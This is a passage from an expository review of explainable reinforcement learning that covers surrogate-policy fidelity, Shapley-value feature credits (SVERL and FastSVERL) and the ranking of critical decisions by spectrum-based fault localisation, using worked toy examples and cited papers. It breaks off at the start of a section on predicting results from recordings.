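# Explaining an agent's policy with one method: describing it, judging it and debugging it

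## What an explanation of a policy is asked to do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that bring high scores. Agents trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go, chess and poker. An agent's policy is the rule that determines how it chooses an action in each situation. No programmer writes this rule, and for most modern agents, people can't work it out by inspecting the trained program.

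Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to put such rules into terms people can follow. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the recent interest to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The literature has grown quickly since, and Saulières (2026), in a survey of the same title, reviews more than 250 papers. People use these methods to learn what an agent does, which of two agents to prefer, or why an agent keeps failing. Some methods are said to help with two or three of these at once.

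### Five cells and two treasures

A robot, the agent, starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 1 holds a treasure worth 1, and cell 5 holds one worth 10. Reaching either treasure ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. The *state* is the agent's situation, here its cell number. Its *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each move, which is 1 or 10 for reaching a treasure and 0 for an empty cell. A *policy*, such as "always go right", gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

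The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it in the standard way:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that goes right from cell 2 collects 0, 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8. If it goes left, it earns 1 immediately.

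A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A step to the right from cell 2 has a Q-value of 9.8 under "always go right" but 0.98 under "always go left", because the left-going robot then turns round and reaches the small treasure two moves late. So the value an explanation reports for an action depends on what the agent will do next, including its mistakes.

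### Why a neural network cannot simply be read

A task with three cells and two actions has six Q-values, which fit in a small table. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives such tables as its simple example of a policy that needs no further explaining, because the user can look up the state and see which action has the higher value.

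However, tables become too large even for simple problems. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) studies a toy version of the video game Pong whose state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. Dividing each into 100 levels gives a table with ten billion rows. The usual solution, as *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) describes, is to have a neural network learn the values instead, since a network can also handle inputs it has not seen before. However, each of the network's parameters is informative only in relation to all the others. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate the action for one state, but no single weight corresponds to "move the paddle under the ball", and the calculation for one state gives little idea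 of what happens in the next.

A policy in a more readable format can still be hard to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) distinguishes following the computation of one action from reading through the entire policy, two tasks that people tend to conflate. In a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an action), computing one action follows a single path from top to bottom, so a tree with hundreds of questions may be easy to follow for any one state but too large to understand as a whole. The paper also cites an argument that there is no consensus on whether people find a tree or a network easier to read.

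### Description, selection, debugging

*Description* means saying what a policy does. Those who want it are mostly people who have to work alongside the agent or answer for it. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, mention clinicians, who need to understand the treatments an agent recommends before they can tell whether these are viable. A description succeeds if it lets a person predict the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, test this by giving someone a state and an explanation and checking whether they name the action the agent takes. Feeling informed is not enough, and Milani and colleagues warn that plausible after-the-fact rationales with no grounding in how the agent decided can raise trust without justification.

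*Selection* means picking the better policy. Amitai and Amir give the examples of a shopper choosing between self-driving cars or home assistants, and a developer choosing between versions of one agent trained with different reward functions or settings. If "better" means a higher return, it is often best to run the agents and compare their scores. An explanation becomes useful where the return leaves out something that matters. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, argues that it may well do so, since the costs of real-world use can be difficult or impossible to write down mathematically. There may then be no single better policy. If one buyer wants the most cautious car and another would give up some caution for speed, an explanation that serves them both should lead them to different cars.

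*Debugging* means finding and fixing faults, and it is developers who want it. They can see from a low return that something is wrong, but as Bekkemoen points out, the return does little to help them find or fix the fault. Suppose the robot in the corridor keeps stepping left for the small treasure. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to plant faults in test agents in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, and two of those faults would produce this behaviour. One is a discount factor of 0.3 where it should be 0.99, which reduces the value of the large treasure to 0.3² × 10 = 0.9, just below the 1 for the small treasure next door. The other is reward clipping, a common training trick that caps large rewards. If the cap is 1, both treasures give the same reward, so the robot goes to the nearer one. "From the start, it goes left" describes both robots accurately,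 but they need different repairs. A developer could tell them apart by placing the robot in cell 3, where it normally never goes. The robot with the low discount factor heads right from there, while the one with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer either side.

Rachum and colleagues have designed a benchmark, with no results yet, that would count debugging as a success if the repaired agent performs well, whether or not anyone can state the cause of the fault. Gyevnar and Towers use "debugging" more loosely, to cover both confirming before release that an agent behaves as expected and investigating faults afterwards. In most of their debugging tests, people predict something about the agent. This blurs the useful distinction between predicting what an agent will do and knowing how to fix it. Someone could predict every step the robot takes from cell 2 without knowing which setting to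 change.

Gyevnar and Towers also call it counterproductive to try to meet all these demands together, because different audiences need different explanations. They argue that what helps a researcher debug an agent will not help an end user decide how far to trust it. Bekkemoen likewise expects that an explanation that suits one task may be a worse choice for another. These claims rest on argument rather than experiments, and they are strongest when the audiences are different people. A single developer may well want to see what an agent does, compare it with an earlier version and repair it.

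### One action or the whole policy

Explanations also differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. An action-level explanation covers a single action in a single state, such as why a car turned right at a particular junction, while a policy-level explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. Many authors call these "local" and "global" explanations. Saulières adds a level in between, which explains a particular sequence of steps.

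The boundary between methods that explain single actions and methods that explain a whole policy is not always clear. Milani and colleagues put the decision trees of Bastani and colleagues, which imitate a trained network, in the first group. Saulières puts them in the second because their main product is a readable form of the whole policy, from which the explanation of any one action follows. Both choices are reasonable, and Saulières states that the field has no agreed classification.

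Some faults fit neither level. In a separate paper, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pool three earlier surveys and count 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain policies and only 11 that explain what happened over one episode. They then describe a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. Ask why it played the song on one occasion and there is nothing to explain, since the song itself is fine. Ask for an account of the entire policy and the fault disappears among everything else the recommender does. Their proposal is to turn the pattern into a number. A *behaviour measure* is any function

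$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes a policy from the set $\Pi$ of possible policies and returns a score for how strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the recommender, $m$ could be the average probability of playing that song over a fixed collection of requests. "Why does it keep doing this?" then becomes "why is $m$ high?". The paper supplies the question and a driving simulator to ask it in, and leaves the method that would answer it to others.

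### Three meanings of "unified"

Papers in this area like to call their work unified, and the word covers at least three different achievements.

Beechey and colleagues offer a theory that uses one mathematical method, the Shapley value, to explain how the things an agent observes affect its actions, its return and predictions of that return. The Shapley value divides a result among contributors by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. The three explanations are separate and can differ. In their example, a car reaches a junction, reads a road sign and turns right, although turning left would have taken it to its destination over the same distance. The sign explains the turn but has no influence on how far the car travels.

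Bastani and colleagues produce one readable decision tree. The same tree is used for every purpose, such as describing the policy or proving that it never loses at toy Pong. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, want what amounts to one interface that combines explanations from several algorithms into a coherent account fitted to the person receiving it. Those algorithms need not share a theory.

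The three claims call for quite different evidence. A theory can be unified without ever having helped a user, and an interface can serve every purpose simply by keeping a different tool behind it for each. It is the single readable object that makes the bold claim, namely that the same explanation will do for description, selection and debugging. Writers who call a method unified should say which of these they mean. (Survey authors also speak of a "unified view" of the field, which is something else again and mostly harmless.)

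### Ninety-nine states that do not matter

*Fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the original policy does, is often cited to support the bold claim. It matters most for a *surrogate policy*, a simpler, readable policy built to imitate the original, where it is often measured as the share of states in which the two choose the same action. Bekkemoen notes that some authors call fidelity "faithfulness" and use the word inconsistently. Milani and colleagues distinguish fidelity from performance, which is how well a policy does at its task. A made-up case shows why they are right to separate the two.

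An episode passes through 100 states. In 99 of them, every action leads to the same next state. In the other one, the action determines whether the return is 1 or 0. This state is an extreme case of a *critical state*, one in which the choice of action strongly affects the return.

| Policy | Decisive state | Fidelity to the original | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original that succeeds | right | – | 1 |
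| Surrogate A | wrong | 99% | 0 |
| Surrogate B | right | 50% | 1 |
| Original that fails | wrong | – | 0 |
| Surrogate C, imitating the failing original | right | 99% | 1 |

Surrogate A copies the successful original in the 99 harmless states but errs in the decisive one. It is close to perfect as a description, since it correctly predicts the original's actions 99 times in 100, but anyone who judged the original by A's results would wrongly conclude that the original fails. Surrogate B copies the original in the decisive state and 49 others. If there are only two actions, B predicts the original's actions about as well as a coin toss, but its return exactly matches the original's.

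Bastani and colleagues prove a very similar result for a family of small problems with $T$ steps, in which the policy to be copied earns a return of $T$. One candidate disagrees with that policy in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, but earns nothing. The other disagrees in a share that does not shrink, but earns $T - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $T = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first earns 0 and the second earns 98.5, yet choosing the candidate with fewer disagreements would select the first.

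Suppose now that the original policy errs in the decisive state, and that surrogate C matches it in the other 99 states but acts correctly in that one. C's fidelity is 99%, as good as A's. But a buyer who studies C to compare this agent with a rival will wrongly believe that the agent succeeds, and a developer who searches C for the fault won't find it, because C does not have it. A surrogate can therefore describe a policy almost perfectly and still mislead people who use it to judge or debug the agent. As Milani and colleagues say of surrogates in general, the explanation is "still the approximated model, not the original policy".

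When Bastani and colleagues build their trees, they weight each state by the gap between the return the original expects there and the return after the worst possible action. For the original that succeeds, only the decisive state has any weight, so A scores zero and B gets full marks. The weighting doesn't help with the original that fails. That policy already takes the worst action in the decisive state, so the gap is zero there, as it is in the other 99 states, and a surrogate's score doesn't drop if it leaves the fault out. This matters little to Bastani and colleagues, who start from a policy that performs well and want a tree that does too, but a developer looking for the fault needs the mistake copied as carefully as everything else.

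## Crediting state features for actions, returns and predictions

Beechey and colleagues explain actions, returns and predictions with a theory called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly to explain returns. The 2025 framework's terms for the three targets are *behaviour*, *outcomes* and *predictions*. All three kinds of explanation divide credit for the result among the state's *features*, the separate values the agent observes, such as a robot's x-coordinate or a car's speed.

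### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley published his method for dividing credit among cooperating players in 1953. It needs a *characteristic function* $v$, which gives the result $v(C)$ that any group $C$ of players would achieve without the others. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-member parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A bill needs a majority, so $v$ is 0 for any single party and 1 for any two or more. If the parties back a bill one at a time, the second party to do so gets the credit, because its votes create the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

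In general, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all players. The square brackets contain what $i$ adds on joining the group $C$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that this is the only division of credit that satisfies four axioms:

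- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the whole difference between everyone taking part and no one doing so, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- *Linearity*: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v)$.
- *Symmetry*: two players who always add the same amount get the same credit, so $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ if $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\})$ for every group $C$ that contains neither.
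- *Nullity*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing, so $\phi_i(v) = 0$ if $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C)$ for every group $C$ without $i$.

Beechey and colleagues must have made a slip when they wrote that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but gives credit to players who add nothing. The slip doesn't affect their results, because they impose all four axioms.

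### Three games with the same players

In SVERL, the players are the features of one state, and a feature joins the group when its value becomes available. The three explanations differ only in the characteristic function.

In the behaviour game, the result is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy gives this probability for a complete state, but it doesn't say what the agent would do if it knew only some of the features. Beechey and colleagues fill the gap with an average:

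$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the values of the known features, and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given those values. So one takes all the states that match what the agent knows, weights them by how often the policy visits them, and averages the probability of the action. If the agent knows nothing, the average covers every state it visits. (For actions on a continuous scale, such as the force a motor applies, the game uses the expected action instead of a probability.)

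In the outcome game, the result is the expected return from state $s$:

$$\tilde{v}_s^{\pi}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game in state $s$ and the original policy everywhere else. A feature therefore gets credit only if hiding it in $s$ alone changes how the agent acts and that change affects the return.

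In the prediction game, the agent keeps all its information and acts as usual. Only the estimate of its return has to do without some features:

$$\hat{v}_s^{\pi}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{v}^{\pi}(s')$$

where $\hat{v}^{\pi}(s')$ is the full-information estimate for state $s'$, made by the agent or by an observer.

According to Beechey and colleagues in 2023, some applied researchers had confused outcomes with predictions. They tried to explain an agent by running SHAP, a popular package for Shapley values, on the agent's estimates of its return. The 2023 paper illustrates the problem with a small grid in which going north is always best. From square 1 the return is 8, and hiding the robot's coordinates doesn't change the return, because the robot goes north anyway. Yet the y-coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the prediction. Someone who doesn't know where the robot is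 would expect a return of 8.5 on average, and would lower this to 8 on learning that the robot is in the bottom row.

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a feature can matter to the outcome without affecting the predicted return. Two perfect players always draw, so the predicted return is zero in every position and no square gets credit for it. But if the opponent threatens to complete a line, the outcome game gives most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

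Averaging over visited states is one way to handle missing features. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies restricted to the known features, the averaged one deviates least from the original in mean squared error. Averaging also works for both good and bad policies, as any explanation meant for debugging must. One alternative is to retrain the agent on fewer features, but the training may not settle on a policy, and if it does, the result is a different agent solving a different problem. Another is to feed the network a placeholder value for "unknown", but a network trained without placeholders has not learned to treat that value as missing information.

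### Two cars at the same junction

This averaging matters a great deal in the example of the car that turns right at a road sign, even though the route to the left is just as short. Each sign has two features, a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction is "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second is "left, 2 miles". Every turn gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives 10. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

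Beechey and colleagues compare two agents that both follow the complete sign but would respond differently to half of it. Agent A uses only the direction and guesses if it can't see it. Agent B can work from either feature. Their probabilities of turning right at the first junction are:

| | Whole sign | Direction only | Distance only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
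| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders. For agent A, revealing the direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 in both orders, so the direction gets a credit of ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For agent B, whichever feature is revealed first raises the probability to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

An observer on the road could not tell these cars apart, because both always see the whole sign. Their credits differ only because the cars would act differently if they saw half of it. SVERL has to assume what a real agent would do in that case, and averaging over visited states always gives agent B's answer. The car makes half its decisions at each junction, and either feature is enough to identify the junction, so SVERL divides the credit equally even if the car's network ignores the distance completely.

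For the return, the first sign earns nothing under either agent. The car collects 8 whichever way it turns. At the second junction, the correct turn gives a return of 9 and the wrong one gives −1, so a guess is worth 4 on average. The sign is worth the difference of 5, which goes entirely to the direction for agent A and splits into 2.5 and 2.5 for agent B. With the averaged policy, the credits for each of the two features are:

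| Sign | Credit for the turn taken | Credit for the return | Credit for the predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The average return over both junctions is 8.5. The predictions differ between the junctions because the first sign lowers the estimate to 8 and the second raises it to 9.

### Features that change together

Direction and distance share the credit because they are perfectly correlated on this route. Another way to average treats the features as independent. It hides the direction by keeping the distance and filling in the direction from a randomly chosen state. A car that reads only the direction would then turn right half the time when the direction is hidden, and always when it is visible. This gives 0.5 to the direction and 0 to the distance, which is correct for agent A.

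However, filling in values independently creates signs the car never meets, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues argue that an agent's response to an impossible state is meaningless, and so are credits based on it. They also doubt the value of guaranteeing unused features zero credit, because neural networks tend to use every input to some extent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) adopts their form of averaging to allow for correlations, and so does *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to build a readable surrogate policy.

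Their argument is good if the question is what information the agent's behaviour depends on. A developer may instead want to know which input the network reads. If the distance sensor breaks, agent A will still drive correctly and agent B may too, but a third car that reads only the distance will not. SVERL gives the features the same credits for all three cars. Independent averaging could distinguish them, but it would test the network on signs that don't exist. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on the user and ask only that users understand the assumption behind it. They also suggest a possible extension that would give the credit to the cause when one feature causes another.

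### When extra information hurts

One of the paper's further examples is a grid of five squares, in which a robot starts with equal probability in the bottom-left square or the one to its right. The right-hand column leads up to the goal, three steps from its lowest square. Every step costs 1, including a step into a wall, and the goal earns 10. The robot's policy is optimal: it goes right from the left-hand square and up from everywhere else. From the two starting squares, the expected returns with some coordinates hidden are:

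| The robot knows | Return from the left square | Return from the right square |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.83 |
| x only | 6 | 7 |
| y only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |

In the left square, a robot that knows neither coordinate goes up with probability 6/7, because the policy goes up in six of the seven visited states. It repeatedly hits the wall, and on average the wasted steps cancel out the whole reward. Knowing only x solves the problem. If the robot knows only y, it can tell that it is in the bottom row, and it goes right one time in three. The resulting credits are 4 for x and 2 for y.

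In the right square, knowing y makes the robot less likely to go up, which is the correct action. The robot would go up with probability 6/7 if it knew nothing about its position, but only 2/3 if it knew just that it was in the bottom row. The credit for y is about −0.17, against 0.33 for x. The policy is optimal, so a negative credit does not by itself indicate a fault.

These figures describe what happens when the robot loses information in a single square. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also calculated a policy-level version for this grid by hiding a feature in every square and averaging the credit over the squares the robot visits. The average is 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. They suggest that a similar calculation for a self-driving car could show which parts of the road system, such as lane markings, are worth improving.

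### Scaling up to 36 features

A state with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible groups of features, and each group needs an average over states, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible as $n$ grows. The largest example in the 2025 framework is Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, which has 16 features, 65,536 groups and about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this example as close to the feasible limit.

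Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the credits instead. Their method, FastSVERL, starts with a network that receives a state with some features masked and has to guess the probability of an action. Many complete states look identical once masked, so the guess with the smallest squared error is the average over them, which is exactly what the behaviour game requires. A further network then learns to output a credit $\hat{\phi}^i$ for every feature by minimising

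$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) - \tilde{\pi}_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}^i(s,a)\Bigr|^2$$

over many states, actions and groups $C$. In other words, the credits of the features in a group should add up to the change in probability that the group brings about. The method divides any remaining error equally among the features so that efficiency holds.

Crediting features for returns is harder, because each combination of a state and a group of features defines a new policy with its own return. Beechey and Şimşek train one network that takes the state and the group as additional inputs, so they don't have to evaluate each policy separately.

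They tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the true credits, the average squared error fell below 0.01 for every network. A squared error just under 0.01 allows a typical error of almost 0.1, which is sizeable compared with the credit of 0.25 that each feature of the road sign received. Errors also carried over from one network to the next. A variant that replaces the masking network with a single randomly chosen matching state avoided this problem and roughly halved the training time.

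In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the networks needed about as many training updates as with 24 features. No one can calculate the true credits at that size. As Beechey and Şimşek point out, a low training error there shows only that the credits match the first network's approximations, which may be wrong. In the one position they present, the credits look sensible. The empty rows of the board get roughly none, as does an early guess that later guesses had made redundant.

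FastSVERL can also explain an agent while it is still learning, which would help a developer watch a fault develop. In the small Mastermind game, the explanations kept up with the changing policy if their network received ten or more updates per policy update. With only one or two, the error rose sharply just as the agent was improving fastest. Continuous states, which most robots have, remain a problem because past experience covers only a few of the states needed for each average.

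### Reading too much into a credit

It is easy to explain a credit after the fact, even when the credit is mislabelled. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues, who invented the method, reported that the y-coordinate of a taxi collecting a passenger matters more than its x-coordinate. They gave the plausible reason that a taxi that doesn't know y is more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a penalty of 10. Two years later, they reported that they had swapped the two coordinates by mistake. They maintain that the earlier discussion was not entirely wrong, but that it looked at only some of the groups of features over which a Shapley value averages. Users of the method can just as easily find a convincing explanation for a mislabelled result.

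Beechey and colleagues treat any such explanation as a hypothesis and test it. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares with mines under them have negative credits for the return. A possible reason is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues calculated each square's credit for the probability of opening that same square and found it to be positive, as the hypothesis requires. They also state that credits measure statistical contributions and do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning.

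A more general objection is that the axioms determine a unique division of credit once someone has chosen the game, but they don't determine the game. At the first junction, the distance on the sign earns 0.25 for the turn, nothing for the return and −0.25 for the prediction. For a car that reads only the direction, independent averaging would give the distance 0 for the turn. Each figure is the uniquely fair answer to its own question. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard separating the questions as one of their main contributions. They are right that some rival methods lack even the axioms' guarantee, since a few can assign different credits to models with identical outputs.

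Rachum and colleagues point out that the 2023 method measures only how useful a feature is for making decisions, so it can give zero credit to one that is central to how the environment works. The distance to the destination largely determines the car's return from the first junction, but the method gives it no credit there. The prediction game does give it credit, which is a good reason to calculate more than one kind.

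### One theory and the three purposes

The behaviour game helps describe an agent, but mostly one action at a time. In Minesweeper, it gives most credit to the one open square that settles where the second mine is, a useful fact that is hard to see from the agent's moves. It doesn't provide a way to predict what the agent does in other states. Someone who learns that the direction on a sign contributed 0.25 to a right turn still doesn't know what the car does at the next sign.

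Averaging the credits for behaviour over all the states the policy visits doesn't solve this, since the average is always exactly zero, as Beechey and colleagues prove. Credits measure deviations from the policy's average behaviour, and those deviations cancel out. In the road sign example, the direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Credits for predictions also average to zero. Credits for outcomes don't generally cancel, but the paper leaves open how to interpret their average.

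The outcome game's credits are a poor basis for selecting a policy, although they are calculated from returns. They add up to the difference between a policy's return and what the same policy would earn with the state hidden, so each policy has its own baseline. In the corridor with two treasures, neither "always go right" nor "always go left" uses the cell number, so the credit is zero for both, even though the first earns almost ten times as much. The calculation also requires the return with all features known, so anyone who can calculate the credits can already rank the policies by return. The credits could still help a buyer choose between two cars with equal returns, if one depends on lane markings and the other on a satellite signal that often fails where the buyer lives.

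The prediction game describes what to expect of an agent, and Beechey and colleagues suggest that it might also help improve one. In their example, a player rolls two dice, may re-roll either or both, and wins if the total is 10 or more when the game ends. On a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 gets a credit of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23. Across all 36 rolls, a die has a negative credit exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls it. It is unknown whether the match would be this neat in more complex tasks, and they leave that question to future work.

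For debugging, we return to the two corridor robots that step left because of different faults. They start in cell 2 and finish in cell 1, so they make decisions only in cell 2. Averaging over one state gives that same state, so the cell number gets zero credit in all three games for both robots. Only the test in cell 3, which their policies never visit, distinguishes them.

SVERL is more likely to help with faults in which an agent relies on something it should ignore, such as a car that steers by billboards. A large credit for the billboards would be a reason to investigate, but it could be a false alarm if the billboards happen to stand wherever the road bends and the car is actually steering by the road. A developer who confirms the fault still has to work out whether to change the training data, the reward or the network. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 framework tests whether people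 find faults faster with these credits, and Beechey and Şimşek call user studies an essential next step.

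## Ranking the decisions that determine success

SVERL divides credit among the features of a single state. One can also divide credit among the decisions an agent makes during an episode, a few of which may determine the result while the rest hardly matter. A ranked list of these decisions looks useful for all three purposes. With it, a viewer could see where to look in a long recording, a buyer could compare two agents in a handful of situations, and a developer could search for a fault in a few places.

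The quickest way to find critical states is to look at the scores that the policy's network assigns to the available actions. According to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a state can count as critical if the gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeds a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for making video summaries of an agent, scores states by their Q-values. Such scores take almost no computation, but they are the network's own estimates. In a faulty agent, those estimates may be wrong in the states that matter most, so it is safer to work from what happens in complete episodes.

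### A method from software testing

To find a bug, programmers can run many tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and look first at the lines that run mainly in failing tests. This is called spectrum-based fault localisation. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) applies it to policies. The method requires running the agent but not seeing inside it.

The user first chooses a default action, such as "repeat the previous action", and a condition for success, such as a return above some threshold. The agent then plays thousands of episodes. Whenever it reaches a state that is new in that episode, the default replaces the policy's action with a fixed probability, which is 0.2 in most of the experiments. If the agent comes back to the state later in the episode, the earlier choice stands. So each episode tests a random set of states $M$ with the altered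 policy

$$\pi_M(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s \notin M \\ \text{default action} & \text{if } s \in M \end{cases}$$

and ends in a pass or a fail. Drawing the set during play avoids wasting runs on states the agent never reaches.

For each state, one then counts the episodes that visited it. Let $D_f$ and $D_p$ be the numbers of failed and passed episodes in which the agent took the default action there, and $K_f$ and $K_p$ the numbers in which it kept the policy's action. One of the four scoring formulas that Pouget and colleagues borrow is called Ochiai:

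$$\text{score} = \frac{D_f}{\sqrt{(D_f + K_f)(D_f + D_p)}}$$

A state's score is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of failed episodes in which the agent took the default action in that state, and the share of episodes with the default action in that state that failed. A high score means that replacing the policy's decision with the default action is associated with failure.

Suppose a robot is walking down a hallway and has to turn at two corners to reach its goal. If it repeats its previous action at a corner, it walks into the wall until time runs out. Six runs might go as follows:

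| Run | Hallway | First corner | Second corner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | pass |
| 2 | default | kept | kept | pass |
| 3 | kept | kept | kept | pass |
| 4 | kept | default | not reached | fail |
| 5 | default | default | not reached | fail |
| 6 | kept | kept | default | fail |

The counts and scores are then:

| State | $D_f$ | $D_p$ | $K_f$ | $K_p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
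| Hallway | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 |
| First corner | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Second corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

The corners rank above the hallway, as they should. But the robot needs both turns equally, and the first corner scores lower only because run 6 passed it safely and failed later. More runs wouldn't close the gap, because with a replacement probability of 0.2, the first corner's score settles at about 0.75 and the second's stays at 1. Tarantula, another of the four formulas, compares the share of failed runs that used the default action with the share of passing runs that did. It gives both corners 1 and the hallway 0.5. Pouget and colleagues use several formulas because none is best for every program.

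(They print the formulas with the policy's own action as the suspect, where the version above has the default action. Taken literally, that would put the most harmful decisions at the top of the list. Their results come out in the intended order, so this is probably a slip in the notation, though the literal version has a use of its own in debugging.)

The rankings look sensible in simple tasks. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the pole is usually close to upright, but states in which it is about to fall score highest. In MiniGrid, where an agent has to find the gap in a wall, turns score higher than steps straight ahead.

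### Keeping only the top decisions

Nobody knows the correct ranking for a complex game, so Pouget and colleagues test theirs indirectly. They build *pruned policies*, which keep the original action in the top-ranked states and take the default everywhere else. If a pruned policy still does well, the ranking must have found decisions that matter. They then record how much of the original policy they have to keep to recover 90% of its performance. Some of their results, with "repeat the previous action" as the default, are:

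| Environment | States kept | States kept, random ranking | Steps following the original | Steps following the original, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The method clearly succeeds in CartPole, where the agent can repeat its last push on nearly 80% of steps and lose at most 10% of its return. In StarGunner, an Atari game, pruning simplifies the policy very little. The pruned policy drops 60% of the states but still follows the original on 99% of its steps, because the agent reached many of the listed states only after a default action had sent it off its usual path.

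The number of steps is the better measure of simplicity, and by that measure the results are mixed. In six of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policy never got back to 90%. In 13 of the other 17, it followed the original policy on at least 84% of steps, and in seven the ranking saved at most one percentage point of steps over a random ranking. The reported figures also favour the method a little, because each point uses the best of the four formulas.

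Pouget and colleagues trace some of the failures to states that the ranking runs never visited, which get the default action. In Boxing, these made up 75% of the states the pruned policy encountered, and the policy recovered only 30% of the original performance. The success condition may also have contributed. In RoadRunner, another of the six, the trained agent scores about 30,000 points, but an episode counted as a success if it scored 600, so decisions that matter only for later points can't rank highly.

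A pruned policy can also be hard to understand, because a neural network still makes the remaining decisions, however few, and the ranking doesn't explain why it makes them. Pouget and colleagues did not test the ranking on people. They cite studies of programmers, which have conflicting results on whether ranked lists of suspicious code help.

### Predicting the result from a recording

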